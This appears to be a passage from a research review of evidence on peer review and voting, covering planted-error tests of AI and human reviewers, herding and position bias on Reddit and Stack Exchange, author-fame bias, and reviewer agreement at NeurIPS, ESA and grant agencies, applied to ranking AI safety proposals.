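Nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The three strongest (Skepthical, plus GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with the long prompt) still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The systems ranked in much the same order at each level of severity.

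Citation errors were usually the hardest to find, probably because the evidence against them is in another document. In astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of them, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could also have fetched the cited papers, but according to its logs it never did. In machine learning papers, reading the sources gave Skepthical no advantage over the best other system. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned that literature well enough to identify many of the false claims.

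The researchers used the clean copies to estimate false positives. On astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of the problems each system reported were judged clearly false, except for two small open models. On machine learning papers, the rate was below 10% for most systems, but ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% for the three single models with long prompts. Mathematical objections were false most often. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, and that module may make some of the same mistakes as the rest of Skepthical.

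### Making errors hard to find

A high detection rate can mean that the errors were easy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawn from a list of 62 kinds of error that included faulty statistics and unjustified causal claims. The first version of the test was useless for comparing models because the errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. He removed a necessary statistical step from one paper and the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure from another.

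In the final version, the best of eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. Running the same model again found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data) and its assurance that the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this.

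All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, far more than we would expect if their mistakes had been unrelated. If all 100 errors had been equally hard and each system had missed them independently at its own overall rate, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be about 1 in 6,500, and the expected number missed by every system would be close to zero. Almost none of the systems noticed one type of flaw, as we would expect from the previous section's argument about shared blind spots.

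Litvak did not measure false positives, and the successful systems made many comments, with the best making 512 on the ten papers. Some of the comments that matched no planted error probably identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody knows how many. A site that published all 512 would have about 50 critiques per paper to sort by vote. Litvak also spot-checked the 100 planted errors instead of verifying each one by hand, and warns against reading much into a gap of a few errors between systems.

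### Quoting a wrong number without lowering the score

All the results so far concern finding errors, but a ranking also needs the flaws to affect the score. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, measured both. They took 60 papers on machine learning and related subjects and had three Claude models, the small Haiku 5.5, the larger Sonnet 5.5 and the still larger Opus 5.5, review each paper in five versions:

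1. The original.
2. One result in the text changed so that it contradicted the rest of the paper.
3. Five results changed in this way.
4. The same five results deleted.
5. The whole experiments section and every table removed.

The changes were small, typically two to four points. An accuracy of 81.8% might become 84.8%, while a table elsewhere still showed the true value. Each reviewer wrote a summary, a list of weaknesses and some questions, and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, where the paper would rank among all submissions to a conference.

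| Reviewer | Reviews quoting a wrong number (five changed) | Score drop, five wrong numbers | Score drop, all evidence removed | Average gap between two reviews of the same original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers, but the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points. Asking Haiku or Sonnet for a second review of the same paper changed the score by more than that. A single wrong number lowered the score by less than one point with every reviewer, even though 57% to 72% of the reviews quoted it.

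This result is less damning than it first looks, for two reasons. A review counted as quoting a wrong number if the number appeared anywhere in its summary, weaknesses or questions, so some reviewers may have repeated an error without recognising it. A small drop in score may also be the right response to a minor error. If a paper gives the correct figure in its table, a sensible reviewer might ask for a correction and leave the score almost unchanged.

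The scores for the version without any evidence are harder to justify, because a machine learning paper with no experiments or tables gives readers no reason to believe its results. Removing the experiments and tables did not lower Haiku's score, and it lowered Sonnet's by 2.5 points and Opus's by about 6. Nguyen and Bagci had planned to test whether wrong numbers lower a score as much as missing ones. They had decided in advance to trust a reviewer's answer only if removing all the evidence lowered the score it gave by at least 10 points. No reviewer met this condition, so they call that test inconclusive. But a score that barely changes when all the evidence is removed is a poor basis for ranking papers by their flaws.

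A second experiment in the same paper had a similar result. AI agents revised 24 drafts containing up to six planted errors each. With no check on their numbers, they left about three errors in each draft. When a program compared every number they edited with the underlying data, they left none. A fresh AI reviewer then gave each set of drafts an average score of 27 out of 100. Nguyen and Bagci also cite earlier work in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers despite raising concerns about their integrity.

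The models could identify the better version when they saw both. In a pilot, a model read the original alongside the version with five wrong numbers and preferred the original in 88% to 94% of comparisons. Its explanations show that it compared the texts and checked the arithmetic. A reviewer who sees only one version has to decide how many points to deduct for an error, and these models apparently had no stable way of doing that. However, proposals being ranked don't come with corrected versions, and two different proposals would be much harder to compare than two versions of one paper.

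On any site that collects critiques and scores separately, the critiques could be accurate and complete yet barely affect the ranking. However many reviews the site averaged, five false numbers would still lower a proposal's score by only two or three points, and better writing or a more fashionable topic could easily make up for that.

### Do human verdicts follow the flaws?

No reviewer in the BMJ trial or Leopold's experiment received a copy without planted errors, so neither study gives a direct human comparison. The BMJ trial comes closer because it recorded reviewers' recommendations as well as the errors they found. Schroter and colleagues thought papers this bad should be rejected. Of the reviewers who went on to a second paper, 70% had recommended rejecting the first, compared with 58% of those who dropped out.

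Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers who rejected a paper had reported more errors in it than those who did not. More than 60% of those who rejected it had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. The BMJ errors were major defects of method, while most of the AI test used small slips in reported results, so comparing the two can't fairly show that people act on the flaws they find and AI reviewers don't. The human pattern is also only a correlation. Careful reviewers may both find more errors and be stricter in general, and someone who dislikes a paper may look for reasons to reject it.

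Comparing the training groups gives some evidence on this, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. On the second paper, the self-taught group found one more major error than the untrained group, and 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, the self-taught group's lead had fallen to about 0.7 errors, but the rejection rates were still 91% and 74%. If finding more errors fully explained the gap in rejections, that gap should have shrunk too. The training covered what editors want from a review, so it may have made people stricter as well as more observant.

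Leopold's reviewers found less than one of the five errors on average, and most of them recommended publication. Their verdicts could hardly reflect errors they had missed. More readers, or more careful ones, could help catch such errors, but they would help much less with the AI reviewers, whose reviews had already identified the error.

### Local errors and missing assumptions

All of these experiments used research papers, not safety plans, and their detection rates probably don't carry over to safety plans. Litvak turned a test that models passed easily into one where the best model missed 29 errors, just by planting different errors. A detection rate therefore depends as much on which errors the experimenter plants as on the reviewers. Comparisons between reviewers who faced the same errors are more informative, as are findings about which kinds of error people and models miss.

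Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents write and revise papers from real data, drew a random sample of the numbers the agents had added or changed, and had people recalculate 122 of them. The people found 16 errors that nobody had planted, most of them small and plausible, such as a rate calculated over slightly the wrong group. When Sonnet 5.5 read the drafts alongside the data and listed the numbers it thought were wrong, it caught four of the 16. When it instead estimated the probability that each number was wrong, flagging every number above a low threshold caught nine, but also produced ten false alarms.

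A planted error is also usually confined to one sentence or equation, and a reader can often find it by comparing that passage with something else in the paper. But a safety proposal can fail without containing a false sentence. For example, a proposal for alignment midtraining could be consistent throughout and still depend on the unstated assumption that a few contrary examples in later training won't undo the midtraining's effect. Baines and colleagues had to run an experiment to show that such an assumption can be wrong, because comparing passages would not have shown it.

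The errors that reviewers missed suggest that they would struggle with flaws that lie outside the text. BMJ reviewers tended to miss errors about a study's context, and the AI systems in Litvak's test missed omissions. Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, a small preliminary study of published reviews with no planted errors, separates errors within a study from errors in the beliefs on which the study rests. Reviewers were better at catching the first kind. The three studies show a similar weakness, though they involve different tasks in different fields.

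A planted-error test closer to the needs of safety research could use the safety argument for debate by Buhl and colleagues, which lists conditions that must hold, including that human judges make no systematic errors. An experimenter could delete that condition, rewrite the argument to hide the gap, and count how many reviewers ask about the judges. Giving other reviewers the intact version would also show how much the missing condition lowers the score. The test would resemble the planted-error exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose. It could measure how well reviewers find flaws that specialists already understand, but not flaws that the whole field has overlooked, because nobody would know to plant them.

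## Experiments on visible votes, position and author fame

The reviewers in the planted-error experiments worked alone, but forum voters usually see a proposal's current score, its place in a list and its author's name before they vote, and any of these can change the vote. Herding is a change in someone's vote caused by seeing how others voted. Position bias is the extra votes an item gets because of its place on the page. Experimenters can measure both by changing scores or positions at random. Random changes are unrelated to quality, so any effect they have on the final ranking is error.

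### One random vote

For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some new comments on a social news site one upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The upvote raised a comment's final score by about 25% on average. The downvote had little lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes two similar experiments on Reddit, a much larger site. Every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014, a program randomly gave the newest post an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Another program did the same for new comments on a post that was gaining popularity. The programs recorded each post or comment's final score four days later, and the researchers removed their own votes before comparing the groups. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and about 96,000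 comments.

| Experiment | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | Little lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | No significant increase | −37% |

All three results show that a single early vote can matter, but they differ on whether upvotes or downvotes matter more. This may be because the sites sort items differently. Muchnik's site ordered comments by time, so a downvote changed only the number that readers saw. Reddit sorts by score, so an early downvote also moves an item down the page, where fewer people will see it and correct the mistake. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why upvotes failed to help Reddit comments.

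The averages for Reddit posts also hide a very uneven pattern. Half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. An upvote left this median unchanged, and a downvote lowered it to 1. The upvote mainly affected the few posts that became popular, making a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The downvote did not reduce that chance. Because a few posts with very high scores dominate the averages, the differences between the groups' average scores were statistically clear only when the researchers excluded the top 1% of posts, although other tests on the full data also found differences.

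*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) gives more detail on the posts. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference, although the researchers had expected an immediate vote to have a larger effect. The effect varied more between communities. Among the 500 busiest subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), an upvote had a statistically significant effect in 22% and a downvote in 21.6%. The researchers therefore could not detect herding in most of these subreddits, though many probably had too few posts for a reliable test.

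These effects are much weaker than those in information cascade theory, where a lead of two votes is enough to make everyone else follow. Real voters lean towards the visible score, but their votes depend mostly on other factors.

### False popularity charts

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) made a much larger change. They ran an online music market where people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. After measuring which songs were popular, they inverted the download counts shown to some later visitors, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors to the inverted markets also downloaded fewer songs overall.

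In an earlier experiment with Peter Dodds, the same researchers ran eight copies of a music market side by side, each with genuine counts, and compared the results with a market that showed no counts. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) explain in *GuessTheKarma* that the songs people liked best when they saw no counts rarely fell to the bottom, and the ones they liked least rarely stayed at the top. The ranks of the other songs were unpredictable.

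Voting may correct early mistakes less easily for safety proposals than for songs. A good song can recover from a bad start because anyone who plays it can hear that it is good. But if a proposal with a well-hidden flaw has an undeserved high score, new readers will often find it convincing, and their honest votes will keep it near the top.

### Separating early votes, position and reputation

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, puts the answer with the most votes at the top by default. An answer with many early votes therefore also gets a better position, and it may have earned those votes by being good. If it later gets more votes, we can't tell from this alone whether the cause was herding, position or quality.

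Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the causes using records of about 1.9 million answers on three of the network's sites, which cover English, mathematics and computer use. They used instrumental variables, a method economists have used to study whether college raises earnings. Able people are more likely to go to college and would earn more anyway, so simply comparing graduates with everyone else is misleading. But people who grow up near a college are also more likely to attend, and living nearby doesn't make them more able, so if they earn more, college is a plausible reason.

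For votes, Dev and colleagues needed something that affects an answer's early votes but not its quality. They chose timing, since an answer that arrives soon after the question has longer to collect early votes. The calculation has two stages:

1. Predict each answer's early votes and position from how quickly it arrived and whether it came first, second or later.
2. See whether answers with a better predicted start went on to receive more votes.

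The prediction does not use the answer's content, so an early lead earned through quality should not count as herding. For reputation, the researchers used the popularity of the questions a person had previously answered. Someone who answers widely read questions collects more points and badges than an equally able person who answers obscure ones.

They found that early votes, position and reputation all affected the votes on all three sites. Compared with the new method, an ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, and that of gold badges, the rarest kind, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. A gold badge had two to three times the effect of a silver or bronze one, while the reputation score printed beside a user's name had a small effect.

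Gold badges mattered about twice as much on the English site as on the mathematics site. Dev and colleagues suggest this is because answers about English leave more room for interpretation. If so, reputation should matter more for a conceptual proposal such as debate than for one that readers can test.

All of these estimates depend on assumptions that the records can't confirm, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size. For early votes and position, they assume that timing affects later votes only through those two things. But a late answer may be better because its author has read the earlier ones, or less useful because someone has already given the obvious solution. The study adjusted for the answerer's reputation, which is only a rough measure of skill. For reputation, the estimates assume that the popularity of the questions people answered in the past is unrelated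 to their ability, which would be wrong if more capable people tend to choose popular questions.

Some experiments also found that an item's position affects its popularity. Dev and colleagues cite one with paid participants in which position affected popularity about twice as much as signs of other people's approval did. Glenski and Weninger describe another, by Lerman and Hogg, in which people rated social media posts shown in several different orders. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences grew and the results were inconsistent. A random order gave the least biased ratings, but people had to look through many uninteresting posts.

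### Votes and independent judgements

A biased ranking can still be useful if the bias is small compared with the real differences between items. *GuessTheKarma* tested this with an online game. Players saw two pictures from Reddit without their scores and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as the picture people would prefer without herding or position bias.

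The picture with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one picture was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Differences within the top quarter meant very little. Similarly, popularity in the music markets separated the extremes but not the songs between them.

Herding and position bias probably don't account for the whole mismatch. Tastes in pictures differ, and when a pair is close, the majority among 50 people depends partly on chance. Reddit's scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs on which players disagreed most and about 75% of those on which they agreed most. Many players also came from a games forum, and their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters.

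Scores were more accurate in smaller subreddits, which is encouraging for small forums. But the game covered only eight subreddits, and even the smallest the researchers mention had 36,000 subscribers.

In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) argue that visible votes can improve a ranking. They ran two short online courses, one on programming and one on art styles. Ten people answered questions in each course and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then voted for the best explanations. Three groups saw a running count of votes, with the most popular explanations first, while a fourth saw no counts and a random order. About 100 new learners per group then studied the group's two top-ranked explanations for each lesson and took a test.

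Learners who studied explanations chosen by the visible-vote groups reported learning more than those who studied the hidden-vote group's choices. They also reported learning more than people who studied explanations the researchers had picked as experts, although this difference did not survive a stricter statistical test. Their test scores were slightly higher on average, but across both courses the advantage over the hidden-vote group was not statistically significant.

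The case for visible votes is weaker than these results suggest. Each course had only one hidden-vote group, so the comparison depends heavily on which explanations 25 people happened to choose. Celis and colleagues also had professors grade every explanation. The professors rated the visible-vote and hidden-vote groups' choices about equally, and rated the experts' choices higher than the visible-vote groups' choices. The professors' grades are probably the better guide for safety proposals, because people can feel that they have learned a lot from an explanation that is wrong.

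The experiment does show that herding need not ruin a ranking. A visible vote count can draw attention to a good item that most voters would otherwise have skipped, and this may sometimes make up for the loss of independence.

### Experts who see each other's opinions

Most voters in these experiments were casual users judging things that take seconds or minutes to assess. Experts who have studied a paper and written down their own view might be harder to sway.

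Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding at ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference where reviewers write separate reviews before discussing each paper. The researchers chose 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. They later invited the reviewer at the other extreme to join, so that the same people would take part whoever spoke first.

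The requests worked well enough for a fair test. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given an average score of 4.03 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. If the first speaker influenced the others, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers in the positive group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% in the negative group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the negative group to 1 point in favour of the positive group. Any influence of the first speaker's opinion was therefore probably small.

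The reviewers may still have influenced each other. In both groups, the people who opened the discussion moved their own scores towards the average, and the scores for each paper ended up closer together. But the reviewers had all read the same reviews by then, and the experiment changed only who spoke first, so it could not measure how much the reviews had influenced them.

Reviewers can also come to agree more without judging better. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and others in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other but not with other pairs. If discussion had led reviewers to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

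*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in two grant competitions at a research university. The 369 reviewers scored proposals, then saw other reviewers' scores and could revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether those other scores were higher or lower. Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. When explaining their changes, those who had seen lower scores also paid more attention to the proposal's weaknesses.

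The direction of the nudge mattered here too, but in the opposite way from Muchnik's experiment, where a false downvote did not sway readers. This could help a safety ranking, because a low score that makes an expert look again may help them find a flaw they had missed. However, the scores that reviewers saw varied at random, so a low one was no evidence of a flaw, and some reviewers will have marked down good proposals.

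### Famous and unknown authors

The WSDM conference, which covers web search and data mining, had always let reviewers see who wrote a paper. In 2017 its organisers assigned each paper to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, report that reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. In the journal version, the odds of a recommendation to accept were about 1.6 times as high for famous authors and for top universities, and about 2.1 times as high for top companies.

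Before the conference assigned the papers, reviewers could bid for those they wanted to review. Reviewers who saw the authors' names were also more likely to bid on papers from top universities and companies.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found that the statistical test used in the WSDM analysis may report a bias that isn't there. Famous authors may write better papers, so the analysis adjusted for quality using scores from reviewers who couldn't see names. But those scores are a noisy measure of quality, so the adjustment is incomplete, and some of the remaining difference in quality can look like favouritism.

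Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Nobel and Novice* by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate, Vernon Smith, and an early-career researcher, Sabiou Inoua. They varied whether the invitation and manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. Of those who reviewed the paper, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. More people also agreed to review the paper when it named Smith.

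This is the strongest evidence that an author's name changes verdicts, because the paper's quality was identical in every case. The size of the effect may be unusual, since a Nobel prize is about as much prestige as an author can have and the experiment used only one paper in one field.

Evidence from ICLR, another machine learning conference, covers thousands of papers but is less decisive about the cause. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell. Papers that reviewers rejected before the change were cited more than those they rejected after it. This suggests that hiding names helped reviewers identify weaker papers, although citations measure attention as well as quality.

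Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Authors may post their papers online before review, so reviewers can often find out who wrote an officially anonymous paper. Authors from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings whether or not they had posted early, but their advantage was slightly larger when they had. Across the whole range of institutions, the extra advantage was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It was concentrated among papers with middling ratings, where a small difference in rating can decide whether a paper is accepted.

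Authors who posted early were also more prestigious on average, so Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound. But reviewers in their study could look up authors' names, and many probably didn't. The effect could be larger on a forum, where the name appears beside the title.

Author fame also affects AI reviewers' ratings. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same 600 papers and varied a one-line description of the author. Describing the author as a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations, rather than a little-known one, raised the average rating from four of the models by 0.2 to 0.6 points. A site that replaced human voters with these models would still have this bias unless it hid authors' names.

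### What a small expert forum should expect

Position bias should carry over to a forum that ranks safety proposals, because even careful experts can't assess a proposal they haven't opened. A technical plan takes much longer to read than a Reddit post, so most readers will get through only a few from the top of the list.

The effect of extra attention depends on the scoring rule. If people vote on proposals directly, attention mostly brings upvotes and the leaders pull further ahead. On AI-Plans, where people vote on critiques, extra readers may also report more weaknesses. Attention could then push a flawed plan down from near the top, while one that nobody opens keeps its score of zero.

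The effect of author fame should also carry over, because expert reviewers showed it in their normal work. In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) proposes replacing journals with an open archive where researchers comment and vote, but concedes that the bias towards famous authors might get worse, since a crowd sees the names by default. Hiding names is also harder in a small field, where many readers will recognise a colleague's ideas. Fame is some evidence of quality, because people with a good record may well write better proposals. But it doesn't help a reader identify the particular flaw in a proposal, and it may discourage them from looking for one.

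Herding is harder to predict. Dev and colleagues cite research showing that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on, so they have little besides the headline and the score to judge by. An expert who votes while scrolling through a list may behave more like these users, but one who reads a proposal and writes a critique before looking at the votes is more like an ICML reviewer and probably about as hard to sway.

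Herding adds few points when few people vote. If a proposal would otherwise end with a score of 5, an 11% herding effect adds about half a point, which is less than the early vote that triggered it. On a forum of this size, who happens to vote may matter more than herding. Karma could make herding worse, however, because one early vote from a popular user may count as several, and the experiments on Reddit never added more than one.

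The result for Reddit comments is the most worrying for a site that relies on critique. A single random downvote cut a comment's average final score by more than a third. Reddit displays only the top 200 comments on a post by default. If critiques of safety proposals are as vulnerable, one early downvote from an annoyed author could push a correct objection so far down that few voters read it.

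## Agreement between panels and the effect of reviewer expertise

The ICML experiment showed that the first speaker has little influence on whether a paper is accepted, but it did not test whether different reviewers would have made the same decisions. To test that, organisers have to send the same papers to two committees that work separately. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice.

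### The same papers, two committees

For the 2014 conference, the programme chairs randomly split the reviewers into two groups and divided the senior members by hand so that both groups covered the necessary specialities. They then picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random, and each group independently reviewed these papers in full. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

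| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with about 35% expected by chance. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but that both accepted only 99 of the same papers.

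In both years, reviewing removed only about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would have produced. Half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again, as people often say when summarising the experiments, but random acceptance would have changed about three quarters of them.

In some of the 2021 cases where the committees disagreed, one had found a serious flaw that the other had missed. But both experiments compared the committees' decisions, not the flaws they found, so they don't measure how often a committee detects a flaw.

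Much of the disagreement comes from differences in opinion about particular papers. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014. After they adjusted for how harsh or generous each reviewer was in general, about half the remaining variation was specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. The square-root rule from the first section implies that neither committee's scores could correlate with the papers' true quality at more than about 0.74, and shared mistakes could make the actual correlation much lower.

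*From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a smaller experiment with more detailed records that Hannah Bast ran at ESA 2018, an algorithms conference. Two committees of 12 people judged the same 51 papers, and their accepted lists overlapped by 58%. They agreed much more about bad papers than about good ones. One committee classed 20 papers as clear rejects and the other 17, and neither considered accepting any paper that the other had classed this way. But of nine papers that one committee thought were clear accepts, the other rejected four.

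Bast thinks this is close to the best a computer science conference can do. ESA has a fairly close-knit community, she matched the two committees for seniority and subject, and she reminded people to reply so that discussions didn't stall.

Full repeats take a lot of work, so researchers have also tried to estimate their results from ordinary review scores. Huang used ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, which disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. In a test against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, the method overestimated how consistent the committees were. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after the reviewers' discussion, so the model counts agreement reached in discussion as evidence about the paper.

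*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) avoided this problem by using scores from before the discussion. It estimated that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Its simulated conference accepted the top 32% of papers by average score. The table compares its results with the real experiments.

| Conference | Papers | Accepted papers that a second committee also accepted | Expected from random acceptance |
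|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 51% | 26% |
| ESA 2018 | 51 | 58% | 24% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 49% | 23% |
| ICLR 2023, simulated | 4,833 | 56% | 32% |
| ICLR 2027, simulated | 40,458 | 47% | 32% |

The ICLR figures come from a model and leave out anything reviewers learn from authors' replies. Most of the fall between 2026 and 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. With about three reviews per paper on a four-point scale, 21% of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff score. A small forum with a handful of votes per proposal will also have many ties and near-ties, and the order of those proposals will mean very little.

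### What discussion does to agreement

Discussion apparently made the ESA panels more reliable, and it may have done so by helping reviewers correct each other. Bast compared how the two committees ranked the papers that they had at least considered accepting, using a measure on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed individual papers. Further debate about the borderline papers did not increase it.

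At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Agreement between panels was worse in a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Discussion had brought the members of each panel closer to one another without bringing the panels closer together, as it did with the pairs of hospital reviewers in the study by Hofer and others.

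Arbuzov and colleagues show how this can happen. In the 2025 data, they replaced each simulated reviewer's first score with the final score of a real reviewer who had started in a similar position relative to the others. This copied the way reviewers move towards each other but added no information about the paper. The correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, yet the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. Real discussions contain new information, so they may do better. But a panel's unanimity after a meeting is still poor evidence that another panel would agree, so a site should record people's views before they talk.

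### Grant reviewers and strong applications

Grant applications resemble safety proposals more than finished papers do, since reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. They estimated the reviewers' reliability at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

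*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news report, explains that each reviewer was consistent in how they related weaknesses to scores, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A site that calculates scores from critiques with a fixed formula would remove this source of disagreement, though it would still need the right formula.

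All 25 applications had won funding, some at the first attempt and some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this makes the zero misleading. Reliability compares differences between proposals with differences between reviewers:

$$\text{reliability of one review} = \frac{\text{variance between proposals}}{\text{variance between proposals} + \text{variance among reviews of one proposal}}$$

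Suppose the variance between all submitted proposals is 1 and the variance among reviews of one proposal is 2. The reliability of a single review is then 1/3. If we keep only the strongest proposals and the variance between them is 0.2, the reliability falls to about 0.09, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

Using data from the NIH and another US organization that reviews grants, Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 when they included the full range of applications. They also showed that with only a few reviewers per proposal, estimated reliability can be zero even when true reliability is higher. So the NIH study does not show that grant review is a lottery. But agreement can be low even across the full range, since the earlier studies they list with no restriction on quality put the reliability of a single review between 0.14 and 0.41.

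The same effect explains part of the decline at ICLR. Between 2023 and 2025, disagreement among reviewers of the same paper fell slightly, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the papers became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high scores.

How much this objection matters depends on how people use the safety ranking. Reviewers do fairly well across the full range of proposals, which is the right test if a funder wants to discard hopeless plans. If the funder wants to choose between the top five, the low figure is the relevant one. A proposal with a well-hidden flaw is also more likely to be among those that look strong.

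*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the funding cutoff. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5, and only scores below 2 counted as fundable, so two reviewers could disagree widely about a poor application and still both reject it.

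Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among expert reviewers of European fellowship and training proposals, even before the reviewers met. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. This result may not contradict the earlier findings, because when nearly every proposal gets a high score, any two reviewers' scores will be close together even if they would pick different winners.

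More reviewers can make up for some of the noise. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If *r* is that figure, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With the three to five reviews per application that these funders typically used, reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

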